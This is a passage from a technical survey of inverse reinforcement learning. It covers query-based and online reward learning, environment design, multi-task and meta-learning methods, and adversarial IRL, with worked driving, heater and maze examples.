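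For example, let s be a parking space that boxes in a neighbour, let the reference state be an ordinary space round the corner, and let the person's θ(s) be −0.37. The learner first offers nothing for using the space. The person leaves, so θ(s) is between −1 and 0. At an offer of 0.5 the person stays, so θ(s) is above −0.5. They leave at 0.25, stay at 0.375, then leave at 0.313, 0.344 and 0.359. After these seven tasks, θ(s) must be between −0.375 and −0.359, and the learner's best estimate is −0.367.

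Every task halves the interval, so after k tasks the midpoint is within 2⁻ᵏ of the true value. Seven tasks are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, and each further decimal place requires three or four more. An accuracy of ε therefore requires O(log(1/ε)) tasks.

The number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because the learner sets a separate R(s) for each state and sees what the person does in all of them. The task count therefore understates how much behaviour the learner observes. With 1,000 states, the seven tasks involve 7,000 choices. The search also relies on the person never making a mistake, since one wrong choice sends it permanently into the wrong half of the interval. Mistakes become more likely as the interval narrows. At the fourth offer in the example, staying was better than leaving by only 0.005 per step, so a soft-optimal person would have chosen almost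 at random unless they were very patient or made very few errors.

The learner can also do without known rewards and change only the environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) first find the person's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states. In every other state, they let the person choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. A binary search finds the α at which the person is indifferent, which places that state on a scale from worst to best. For d states this takes O(log(d/ε)) environments. The method identifies the reward only up to its scale and a constant, because no known reward sets the unit. Amin and Singh call this remaining ambiguity representational, since it makes no difference to behaviour in any environment,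 and use "experimental unidentifiability" for the ambiguity that more environments can remove.

### When tasks simply arrive

A learner that can't choose its tasks can still learn from corrections. In the second protocol of Amin and colleagues, the learner proposes a policy for each task as the task arrives. The person accepts the policy if it is at most a tolerance ε worse than their own best. Otherwise, the policy counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they would have done. The tasks may come in any order, even one an adversary picked to make the learner fail.

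A list x of d numbers, giving the discounted share of time spent in each state, summarises a policy, whose value is the weighted sum (θ + R) · x. The learner keeps a region of values of θ that it has not ruled out, in the shape of an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball in d dimensions. It proposes the best policy for c + R, where c is the centre of the region. If the person rejects this policy x and demonstrates x\*, the learner knows two things:

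(θ + R) · (x\* − x) > ε, because the person's policy is better by more than ε

(c + R) · (x\* − x) ≤ 0, because by the learner's estimate its own policy was at least as good

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (θ − c) · (x\* − x) > ε. So θ lies on one side of a hyperplane through the centre c, and the learner can discard everything on the other side. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining region and repeats the process. Because R cancels, corrections from parking and from motorway driving all shrink the same region.

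The new ellipsoid bulges out beyond the half that it encloses, so progress is slow. In ten dimensions, each correction is guaranteed to remove only about 4.4 per cent of the volume. But the volume can't shrink for ever, because no cut removes a candidate that is within ε/2 of θ in every coordinate. Comparing the starting volume with this floor gives the maximum number of mistakes:

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

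For d = 10 and a tolerated average loss of ε = 0.1 per step, this is about 1,065 corrections, whether the learner faces two thousand tasks or two million.

Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Their adversary asks about one state at a time and sets R so that staying and leaving are equally likely to be right, given everything the learner has seen. Any learner then errs about half the time, and each answer halves the interval for only one state. A learner that picks its own tasks needs about as many individual choices from the person, but each task includes d of them. The gap between the two bounds is wide, and for d = 10 and ε = 0.1 the lower bound guarantees only about five mistakes.

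People are more likely to show a single example than a complete policy. Amin and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which the person watches the learner act, stops it when it does something clearly bad, and shows what they would do from that point. They start from there because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach the situation in which the learner went wrong. Single examples are noisy, so the learner averages a batch of them before each cut, and the bound rises to the order of d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

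In 2026, work on a nearly identical problem, online inverse linear optimisation, produced much better bounds for large d. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, describe a resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician chooses. They measure the total shortfall of the recommendations by the physician's own criterion, instead of counting mistakes above a threshold. The best practical bound on this total in 2021, from Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues' *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, grew with the number of patients T, as d log T. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, proved that the total can stay below a constant times √d for any number of patients, which is the best possible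 order. That constant was about two million, and the algorithm had no polynomial bound on its running time. Gupta and colleagues brought the total below 13√d with a polynomial-time algorithm.

These figures assume that the physician's criterion is a vector of length at most 1. In repeated IRL, θ can have length up to √d. A known R cancels in Gupta and colleagues' argument, as it does for the ellipsoid method. With the longer θ, their theorem implies at most 12.75d/ε corrections. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,275, slightly worse than the ellipsoid method. For d = 100 and the same ε, it is 12,750, compared with about 121,000 for the ellipsoid method.

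The mistakes may never stop even when the total shortfall is bounded, because an endless series of shrinking shortfalls can have a finite sum. Sakaue doesn't claim that they stop, but *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) shows that they do in some problems where the options consist of whole numbers, such as how many of each item to buy.

### Few corrections, unknown reward

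None of these bounds guarantees that the learner finds θ. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, even though every θ that fits that demonstration remains possible. Similarly, a car that has never had to park near a school will have had no corrections about parking there.

The estimate of θ, the physician's criterion, may not improve. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues starts from an estimate of zero, which is at most 1 away from θ. Their theorem guarantees only that later estimates stay within about 1.46 of θ, so after any number of good recommendations the estimate may be further from θ than the initial zero was.

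Amin and colleagues prove a partial converse. If no possible task could lead the learner to make another mistake, its estimate is within ε of θ in every coordinate. But the learner can't tell from a long run without corrections that it has reached this point, because those tasks may not have been ones that would reveal its remaining errors. It may still make a large mistake on the first unfamiliar task.

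### Changing the goal in an unchanged environment

It is often easier to give a person new goals than new surroundings. An employer can send a driver on a different errand every day over the same roads. A second environment can identify a reward that one environment leaves ambiguous, so we might hope that a second goal, or a hundredth, would do the same. If θ may depend on actions as well as states, no number of goals is enough. Take any potential Φ and define

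θ′(s, a) = θ(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

For any known goal R, the total reward θ′ + R is θ + R plus the same shaping terms, which depend on the dynamics but not on R. Shaping doesn't change the person's choices, whatever R is, so the observer can't distinguish θ from θ′ by changing the goal while the dynamics stay the same.

With the heater, for example, the person who likes the customary button and the person who likes warmth respond to payment in the same way. If the observer pays them 1 for every press of "stay", the probability that each presses it in the cold room rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Paying for other presses, or for time in the warm room, would also affect them equally.

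If a person is soft-optimal, we can learn as much about θ from one goal as from any number of goals. Extra goals do help if the person is a perfect optimiser, because the smallest payment that would make them switch buttons measures how much better the preferred button was. But this measurement can't remove the ambiguity from shaping.

The binary search above could identify θ by changing only R because Amin and colleagues let θ depend only on the state, which rules out shaping when the actions lead to sufficiently different places, and because the search used an environment made for the purpose. They also prove that a learner who can choose R can identify θ in any fixed environment with positive "spread".

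The spread is the d-th largest singular value of the table formed by subtracting the average time-share list from each policy's list x. It is zero if some weighted sum of the time shares is the same under every policy, as a driver's time in the rain is, and then no R can reveal a preference about that sum. When the spread is positive, the error in θ is at most ε√((K − 1)/2) divided by the spread, where K is the number of policies in the table. The learner tests its estimate c by setting R = −c, which would make all policies equally good if c were correct. Any preference the person still has among them must come from an error in c.

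If θ could depend on actions, x would have to list the time spent on each state-action pair. Every environment with two or more states would then have zero spread, since shaping adds the same total reward to every policy. The guarantee therefore depends on the person caring only about which states they are in. Someone who enjoys driving for its own sake, or who hates asking for directions, has preferences about actions too.

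### Choosing which environment to watch

An experimenter usually has only a limited set of environments to choose from. Amin and Singh simulated this with agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where the experimenter could decide only where to put the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. A greedy algorithm picked each maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible, assuming the agent would respond in the least helpful way. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the greedy algorithm reached after 16. An error of 0.97 is large enough to miss one of the small rewards altogether. With any single maze, the error was above 5.

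Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment in which they expect the current estimate to perform worst. In their example, an expert avoids lava and walks to the nearest of three goals. Watching the expert in the same maze again reveals only that goal, while new mazes where other goals are nearest reveal the rest. Their method worked well in experiments, but has no guarantee about how many demonstrations it needs.

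Villin and colleagues supplied such a guarantee in November 2026 for an algorithm with two phases. In the warm-up, the learner watches the expert in each available environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. It needs this estimate because how much it can learn from an environment depends on what the expert wants. In the active phase, it uses the estimate to compute which aspects of the reward it could learn from each environment, and how precisely. It then watches the expert in the environment that would add most to what it has already learned, updates the estimate and repeats.

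After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst loss across the available environments is at most on the order of d⋆ × d_U/(nm), ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the environments can jointly reveal, and d⋆ is a similar number that allows for noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps visiting all the environments in turn (round-robin), the analysis guarantees only a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U.

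The guarantee for an environment outside the available set has a second term, which more data doesn't reduce. It covers aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the available ones reveal. If every available kitchen has a gas hob, the learner may never discover a preference that affects the cook's behaviour only on an induction hob. Choosing better among the gas kitchens doesn't help, so the experimenter has to add one with an induction hob.

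Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten environments to choose from and saw 100 demonstrations in all. An agent then used the learned reward in 1,000 new environments, and the table gives its worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, the ten environments were meant to differ from one another by similar amounts. In the "uneven" sets, some were much more unusual than others.

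| How the learner chose environments | Even sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One fixed environment, copying the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the even sets, seeing several environments made a large difference, but their order hardly mattered. In the uneven sets, compared with using a single environment, choosing well reduced the loss more than round-robin did. Round-robin used most of its demonstrations in environments that could add little new information. The last two rows show that, with a single environment, an agent that copied the expert's actions did better in new environments than one that planned with a reward inferred from the same demonstrations.

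The learner did best without a warm-up, so the proof, which requires one, doesn't cover the version that worked best. A warm-up lasting a third of the budget raised the loss on the ten uneven environments themselves by about 15 per cent, and spending the whole budget on it, which amounts to round-robin, roughly tripled the loss. The proof also doesn't explain why active choice beat round-robin here, because its bound is better than round-robin's only when the environments outnumber the aspects of the reward to learn. Here there were ten environments and a reward made up of 100 numbers.

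The difference was larger in a set of 100 49-square mazes with up to three reachable goals each. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as round-robin did with 100. Fixing the whole sequence of mazes in advance did worse than round-robin, so the advantage came from reacting to what the expert had done.

About a third of these mazes were unsolvable, with every goal walled off, and the learner often chose them. In a solvable maze, the expert mostly heads for the goals, which hides any weaker preference. When no goal is reachable, a soft-optimal expert moves completely at random if it is indifferent among the squares it can reach, but drifts towards a corner it slightly prefers. Random movement therefore shows that the reachable squares are equally rewarding. The rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues tends to avoid such mazes, because an agent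 with the wrong reward can't lose much when no goal is reachable.

The inference works because the simulated expert follows the soft-optimal formula exactly and the learner knows the expert's noise level. A person in a maze with no way out might sit down or search the walls for a hidden door, and the algorithm would infer from either that the person prefers certain squares. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to experts who depart slightly from the model, but this adds a loss that more demonstrations can't remove. If the learner assumes the wrong noise level, that loss grows with the square of the relative error. All of their experiments used simulated experts in environments small enough to list every state, with known dynamics and rewards that were linear in known features.

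## How do methods share information between tasks with different rewards?

A cook who makes soup one day and a birthday cake the next wants something different each time. Nobody can write down a reward for "a good cake" that the observer could subtract, so the observer has to infer a separate reward for every task. If each demonstration is labelled with its task, the observer could fit each task alone, fit one reward to all the data, or look for something in between.

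### Separate fits and merged fits

Fitting each task separately wastes data. Gleave and Habryka point out that the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks. An observer who learns from watching a cook make soup that the cook keeps hot pans away from children must learn it again when the cook makes a cake. Each task also covers only part of the environment. Tran and colleagues explain that a demonstrator who rarely errs gives clear evidence about preferences but visits few states. Frequent errors lead a demonstrator through many states, but the choices made there are almost random.

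Merging the data solves both problems, but it produces the wrong reward when the tasks have different rewards. Suppose that at one junction the motorway is worth 2 more than the back road when a person drives to work, and 2 less when they visit a friend. A soft-optimal person takes the motorway on 88 per cent of drives to work and 12 per cent of visits. If the two trips are equally common, the merged record shows the motorway on half of all drives. The reward that best fits this record gives both roads equal value, which is wrong for both trips, and observing more drives makes the observer more certain of this wrong reward.

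Tran and colleagues tested how well a single reward fitted to all the tasks matched each task's true reward. They used three simulations: driving on a multi-lane road, collecting coloured objects in a grid of four rooms, and choosing items from a recommender system. In states that appeared only in other tasks' data, the correlations between the fitted and true rewards were 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 with 100 decisions per task. With 10,000, they were still only 0.09, 0.15 and 0.00.

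### Pulling each task towards the average

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each task's reward comes from the same unknown probability distribution. The observer starts with a prior over possible distributions and infers the distribution along with the rewards, so the data determine how much the tasks share. If the cook used little salt in nine dishes, the inferred distribution will favour a dislike of salt, and the observer will expect the same in the tenth dish unless there is strong evidence otherwise. If the nine dishes varied widely, the inferred distribution will be broad, and the observer will rely almost entirely on data from the tenth dish.

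The simplest algorithm for this model works by guessing:

1. Draw a candidate distribution over rewards from the prior.
2. Draw a reward and a noise level for each task from the candidate.
3. Work out how probable these draws make all the demonstrations together.
4. Repeat many times and average the rewards, giving more weight to the draws that made the demonstrations more probable.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, like Ramachandran and Amir, make the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value, but they call any such formula awkward and hard to justify. They also offer a version in which the observer only has to specify how far from optimal the demonstrator is likely to be. This version needed fewer samples with longer demonstrations.

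They tested the first version on 20 tasks in small random environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task. It led to better policies than a model that gave all the tasks the same reward. As the number of tasks increased, it improved while the single-reward model slowly got worse. The test favoured this version because the task rewards came from the kind of common distribution it assumes. The main obstacle is inference, which Gleave and Habryka describe as computationally intractable even for finite environments of moderate size.

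Gleave and Habryka keep the idea of a common distribution but replace the full Bayesian calculation with a penalty. Each task i has its own feature weights θᵢ, and θ̄ is the average over all the tasks. For each task, the method maximises

(average log-probability of the demonstrations) − (κ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

Here κ, which they write as λ, sets the strength of the penalty. The method climbs the gradient

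F(τᵢ) − F(πᵢ) − κ(θᵢ − θ̄)

F(τᵢ) is the feature counts in task i's demonstrations, and F(πᵢ) is those of the soft-optimal policy under the current weights. The first two terms are the ordinary maximum causal entropy update, and the last term pulls the weights towards the average. The average isn't known in advance, so the algorithm recomputes it as the weights change. The printed objective adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would push the tasks' weights apart, but the printed gradient has the right sign.

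The junction shows what the penalty does. Let θ be the amount by which the motorway beats the back road, and suppose that other errands have settled the average at 1, so the person usually takes the motorway on 73 per cent of drives. The observer has one record of a drive to the dentist, and the person took the motorway. If the observer fits this task alone, θ grows without limit, because only an infinite preference makes the observed choice certain. With the penalty, the gradient is

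1 − P(motorway) − κ(θ − 1)

For κ = 0.1, this is zero at θ = 2.1, so the observer predicts the motorway on 89 per cent of drives to the dentist. For κ = 1 the prediction is 77 per cent, close to the figure for the average errand. For κ = 0.01 it is 97 per cent, which is a strong prediction for an observer who has seen only one drive.

Gleave and Habryka compare the penalty to a Gaussian prior centred on the average. A prior loses influence as evidence accumulates, but the penalty does not, because F(τᵢ) is an average over demonstrations. Ten drives to the dentist, all by motorway, would give the same θ of 2.1 as one. For the penalty to act like a prior, the observer would have to reduce κ as the number of demonstrations grows.

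### Gold and silver in a small grid

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty in a 9-by-9 grid of walls, dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. Under reward A, silver was valuable and gold was neutral. Reward B reversed this, and under reward A+B both were valuable. All three rewards treated dirt, grass and lava alike. The learner wasn't given the contents of the cells and had to infer a reward for each cell separately.

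One of the three tasks was the target. The learner received between 1 and 100 trajectories for it and 1,000 for each of the other two. Gleave and Habryka then used the inferred reward to plan a policy in the same grid, and scored that policy by the true reward. They ran the whole experiment five times.

With the penalty, two trajectories from the target were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and one was enough in the best run. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 in its best run, and several runs still had negative scores after 100. Merging all the trajectories worked for A+B, because a policy that collects only gold or only silver is nearly optimal there. For A and for B, the merged reward never led to a positive score.

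The learner could use the other tasks to learn which cells to avoid, and the target's own trajectories to learn which metal mattered. Without any trajectories from the target, every method failed on both A and B. The learner that succeeded with two target trajectories also had 2,000 from closely related tasks, which the comparison doesn't count. If the demonstrator were a person, someone would have to collect those too.

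The strength of the penalty, κ, mattered most when data were scarce. The middle setting, κ = 0.1, gave the highest average score and the most consistent results. Results varied widely between runs at κ = 0.01 and κ = 1. Gleave and Habryka suspect that at κ = 1 the target's reward depended too much on which trajectories happened to come from the other tasks. With 20 trajectories from the target, all the settings were near-optimal.

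These scores measure imitation, since the agent acted in the same grid used for the demonstrations. They don't show whether the inferred reward would still work in a grid with different walls.

### Learning a starting point

A penalty on distance from the average makes sense when the weights mean the same thing in every task, as they do when each weight is the value of a particular cell. A neural network's parameters don't have fixed meanings like this. Gleave and Habryka note that a small change in one parameter may alter the reward greatly, while a large change in another may barely affect it. Researchers have therefore turned to meta-learning, which uses many training tasks to make the next task quick to learn.

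Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a starting point for the reward network. For each training task, they divide the demonstrations into two sets. They adjust the network from the current starting point by gradient descent on the first set, then check how probable the adjusted reward makes the second set. They change the starting point to make the second set more probable on average across tasks, and repeat. The starting point doesn't have to be a good reward for any task, as long as a few gradient steps from it lead to one.

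An alternative is to train one network on all the tasks together, which is the merged fit again, and then adjust it to the new task. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to a place or object, or pick an object up and take it somewhere else. They trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on new ones, with five demonstrations of each. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent completed when it planned with the learned reward. The agent in the copying row had no reward and imitated the demonstrated actions.

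| Method | Pick and place, training houses | Pick and place, new houses | Navigation, training houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 0.4 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 12.0 |
| One merged reward, then adjusted | 37.3 | 38.3 | 83.7 | 89.7 |
| Each task from scratch | 42.4 | 48.1 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Meta-learned start, before adjustment | 6.0 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Meta-learned start, then adjusted | 52.3 | 56.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |

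Starting from the merged reward worked worse than starting from random parameters, so using the thousand earlier tasks in this way did harm. The meta-learned start helped most with picking and placing, where the reward has to change once the agent is holding the object. It made little difference to navigation, where the other IRL methods already did well. The meta-learned start was also nearly useless until the learner adjusted it using the five demonstrations of the new task.

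Xu and colleagues also used a navigation game in which the agent saw the map from above and had to reach one object, avoid two others and prefer dirt to grass. They gave the learner demonstrations on one map and tested the reward on another with the same objects in different places, so this was a test of prediction. The meta-learned start did much better than learning from scratch with a handful of demonstrations, but learning from scratch caught up with 20 or more. The earlier tasks reduced the number of demonstrations needed but did not lead to a better final reward.

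This method resembles the penalty on distance from the average. A few small steps can't take the network far from its starting point, so the starting point acts like the centre of a prior. Xu and colleagues explain that the match with a Gaussian prior is exact when the log-likelihood is quadratic in the parameters, and only a coarse approximation for deep networks. As with any prior, the starting point helps only if the new task resembles the old ones.

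The method must also solve a planning problem at every update, which requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states. Gleave and Habryka tried to avoid this by meta-learning with adversarial IRL. However, in a mountain-car task where the goal could be on either side, even the single-task method failed, as did the meta-learner.

### Learning a code for the task

Another form of meta-learning keeps one reward network for all the tasks and gives it an extra input, a code that stands for the task. In Yu, Yu and colleagues' *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), a second network, the encoder, reads one demonstration and produces the code. If the tasks are journeys to different places, the code might represent the destination. The reward network doesn't have to be adjusted for a new task, because the encoder only has to read the new demonstration.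 The training demonstrations don't need task labels.

The reward network could learn one average reward, whatever the code. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues add a term to the training objective that increases the mutual information between code and behaviour, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. When an agent acts on the reward for a given code, the encoder should then be able to infer the code from the agent's behaviour.

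They tested the learned reward in a maze. The learner saw one demonstration of a route to a new target, and then the researchers moved the barrier to the other side of the maze. They trained a new agent from scratch on the inferred reward and scored it by how close it stayed to the target, where scores closer to zero are better. The new agent scored −9.04, compared with −5.37 for an expert trained on the true reward and −29.07 for an agent trained on a single merged reward. Imitation policies, including one that used the same codes, scored about −29 because they still headed for the side where the gap used to be.

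In a harder test, Yu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged walker, which then had to find a new way to move in the demonstrated direction. The agent trained on the inferred reward scored 153, compared with 331 for the expert and −76 for the agent trained on the merged reward. In both tests, the code carried enough information about the goal for an agent to pursue it in a new way. However, the goals were simple, varying only in maze position or walking direction, and a code for what someone wants from a dinner would have to carry far more information.

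*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the code more broadly, as a summary of everything that differs between tasks, including the reward, the dynamics and the starting state. Such a code can help an agent choose actions even if the code does not separate what the person wants from what the environment allows.

Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) also use task codes in *SMILe*, but they give the code to a policy and don't try to recover a reward. They say that methods which recover only a policy are more accurately called imitation learning. They trained a simulated running robot to match the speed in a demonstration, using four demonstrations for each training speed. On new speeds between 0.05 and 2.95, it missed by 0.18 on average, while a policy trained to copy the expert's actions missed by 0.93. This is a large gain in imitation, but it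 doesn't show whether the robot would keep to the demonstrated speed on an unfamiliar surface.

*Generalize and Guide* (2026) still describes meta-learning as the most common approach to IRL from few demonstrations. Its own method is designed to learn a single target task from little data rather than to adapt quickly to a family of tasks.

### Mixing a few common patterns

An average across tasks is a poor guide if the tasks differ from it greatly in several ways. Speed may matter most on one errand, saving money on another and a pleasant drive on a third. Tran and colleagues instead assume that every task's behaviour is a mixture of a few common patterns, in proportions that vary by task.

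They state this assumption in terms of log-odds. In each state, they pick a reference action and record the logarithm of each other action's probability divided by the reference action's probability. They arrange these numbers in a table with one row per task and one column for each state and action. If every row is a weighted sum of the same k rows, the table has rank k. The method learns these k shared rows and each task's weights.

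Suppose there is a single pattern and two junctions, X and Y. On drives to work, the person takes the motorway at X with log-odds of 1, or 73 per cent of the time, and at Y with log-odds of 2, or 88 per cent. On drives to the dentist, they take it at X with log-odds of 0.5, or 62 per cent, and have never passed Y. Because there is only one pattern, the row for the dentist must be half the row for work. The log-odds at Y must then be 1, which predicts that the person would take the motorway there on 73 per cent of drives to the dentist. The observer can therefore predict choices at a junction the person has never passed on this task, even though the two tasks have different preferences.

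Tran and colleagues make their assumption about choices rather than rewards, partly because the observer can see choices and so can test it. Even if the rewards combine only four features, the log-odds of choices may need more than four patterns, because planning turns rewards into choices nonlinearly.

The first of the method's two stages fits the patterns and weights to the recorded choices from all tasks at once, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary patterns. This stage only predicts actions from states and task labels, and requires no planning.

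The second stage turns choices into rewards. Choices don't determine the value of each state, so Tran and colleagues normalise the rewards by assuming that in every state, the average reward over the actions, weighted in a known way, equals a known number. In their experiments, all actions count equally and the number is zero. Under this assumption, the reward for a mixture of patterns is the same mixture of the patterns' rewards. The slow calculation is therefore needed only once per pattern. With four patterns and 128 tasks, it runs 4 times instead of 128, and the method was between 4 and 13 times as fast as fitting each task separately.

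This fast way of mixing the rewards omits a task-specific correction needed to convert log-odds to log-probabilities. The theoretical guarantees apply only to the exact version, which includes the correction. In 12 comparisons, the fast version was better in five, the exact version was better in five, and two showed no clear difference.

### Which tasks have to visit which states

The method can fill a gap in one task's data only if the tasks that do visit the missing state together reveal how every pattern affects choices there. Suppose there are two patterns, hurry and thrift, and the only errands that cross a toll bridge are entirely about hurry. The observer learns how hurry affects choices at the bridge, but not how thrift does, no matter how many crossings they record. Each task must also visit enough different states for the observer to work out its own mixture of patterns.

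Tran and colleagues make this precise with a coverage condition. Any error that leaves the estimated table with roughly the assumed low-rank structure must change the predicted choices for at least one combination of task and state in the data. They measure coverage by a number c₀, the smallest effect that an error of a given size could have on the observed choices. If c₀ is positive, the bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. It is also inversely proportional to c₀, so an observer with half the coverage needs about four times as much data for the same guarantee.

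The researchers tested whether coverage matters in this way by deleting data and refitting the model. At each selected state, they found the combination of patterns that the tasks visiting that state revealed best, then gradually removed observations from the tasks that contributed most to it. They removed the same number of observations from matched control states without targeting particular tasks, and removed none from a third set of states. The more data they deleted from the targeted tasks, the larger the error in that combination became. The extra error relative to the control states was concentrated in that combination and largely absent from the others, which suggests that the damage depended on which tasks lost data and not only on how much was deleted.

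### Rewards where a task has never been

Tran and colleagues measured how well each task's inferred reward correlated with its true reward in states visited in other tasks but not in that one. The table gives the results for 128 tasks. The clustering method sorts the tasks into four groups with one reward each, and gives each task a blend of the four rewards.

| Method and decisions per task | Driving | Four rooms | Recommender |
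|---|---|---|---|
| Common patterns, 500 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Each task alone, 500 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters, 500 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Common patterns, 100 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Each task alone, 100 | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Four clusters, 100 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

With 500 decisions per task, the pooled method's gain over separate fits was largest in the recommender, where simulated users tired of a topic after clicking on it a few times. A user who loves one topic produces few records of what happens when they tire of other topics, but users with other tastes supply those records. With 10,000 decisions per task, separate fits came close to the pooled method in the driving simulation but remained well behind in the other two settings.

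Increasing the number of tasks from 8 to 128, with 500 decisions each, hardly changed the pooled method's correlations, perhaps because eight tasks were already enough to learn the main patterns. More tasks did help when Tran and colleagues learned the patterns from one group of tasks, froze them, and estimated only the mixtures for new tasks. Enlarging the first group from 8 to 128 tasks raised the correlation for the new tasks by about 0.15.

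Tran and colleagues also tested prediction by making the recommender offer each user's favourite topic less often. Agents used the inferred rewards to plan for the new conditions, and the pooled method earned the largest share of the best possible return. Its share did not fall measurably as the agents spent more time in states the user had never visited. The share earned by two methods that fit each task separately fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional tenth of the time spent in those states. They ran this test only in the recommender, because ordinary behaviour in the other two simulations already revealed most of what mattered for the reward.

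The observer must choose the number of patterns. Results got gradually worse when it was too low, but setting it too high did little harm. All of these tasks are synthetic, with preferences built from four features. Tran and colleagues leave tests on real behaviour to future work, and real people's tasks may not share so few patterns.

### What the normalisation decides

Pooling reduces the number of demonstrations needed per task, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity between rewards that fit the same behaviour. If the features can express potential shaping, the observer can add the same shaping terms to every task's reward without changing anyone's behaviour. The average weights shift by the same amount as each task's weights, so the penalty on distance from the average doesn't change either. The original and shaped rewards therefore fit equally well under this method.

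Tran and colleagues' method chooses between rewards by normalising them. The normalisation must hold for every task, and the observer must know it in advance. Setting the average reward to zero in every state rules out one state being more pleasant than another whatever the person does there. Tran and colleagues normalised the true rewards in the same way before computing the correlations, so the correlations don't include errors that a wrong normalisation would cause.

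Such errors can be large, as in the example of the heater with two buttons. Suppose the person has the warmth reward, which adds 2 for being in the warm room and 0.39 for pressing the customary button. If the observer assumes that the two buttons' rewards average zero in each room, the only reward that fits is 0.69 for the customary button and −0.69 for the other. Apart from a constant, this is the button reward, which does not depend on temperature. If the two buttons then swap effects, the observer predicts that the person will press "stay" in the cold room with probability 0.20. The true probability is 0.65, because the person wants the warmth that "stay" now brings but still slightly likes pressing "switch" when it is cold.

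The observer could avoid the mistake by setting the average reward 2 higher in the warm room, but they would already have to know how much the person likes warmth. They would not learn this by watching a hundred other tasks with the original wiring.

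## Why do learned rewards fail when a new agent is trained on them?

Different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Agents trained on them can behave differently in a new environment, but in the original environment they all reproduce that behaviour. This ambiguity alone therefore does not explain why a learned reward would fail where it was learned. Yet neural-network rewards have failed there, and some researchers now check for this with a retraining test. They freeze the learned reward, discard any policy trained alongside it, train a new agent from scratch on the reward, and see whether the intended behaviour returns.

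### How adversarial IRL works

Maximum causal entropy IRL computes a soft-optimal policy for every guess at the reward. This is affordable in a small grid but not for a robot arm, which moves through a continuous range of positions under dynamics that nobody has written down. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the calculation by training a reward and a policy together. They borrow the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. In adversarial IRL the policy produces the imitations, and the discriminator gives the probability that an action came from the demonstrator:

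D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

The policy's own probability π(a|s) is known, so the discriminator has only f to learn. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D rises on the demonstrator's actions and falls on the policy's.
3. Compute the policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).
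4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The term −log π is the entropy bonus of the soft-optimal model, so f plays the part of the reward.

Suppose the person driving to work takes the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings and the back road on the rest, while a policy starts by choosing evenly. With the best possible discriminator, the policy's reward for each road is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the person takes it to how often the policy does. The reward is log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for the motorway and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for the back road, so the policy shifts towards the motorway. When it also reaches 73 per cent, D is one half and the reward is zero for both roads, so the policy stops changing. At that point f is log 0.73 = −0.31 for the motorway and log 0.27 = −1.31 for the back road, and the gap of 1 is the true difference between the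 roads' Q values.

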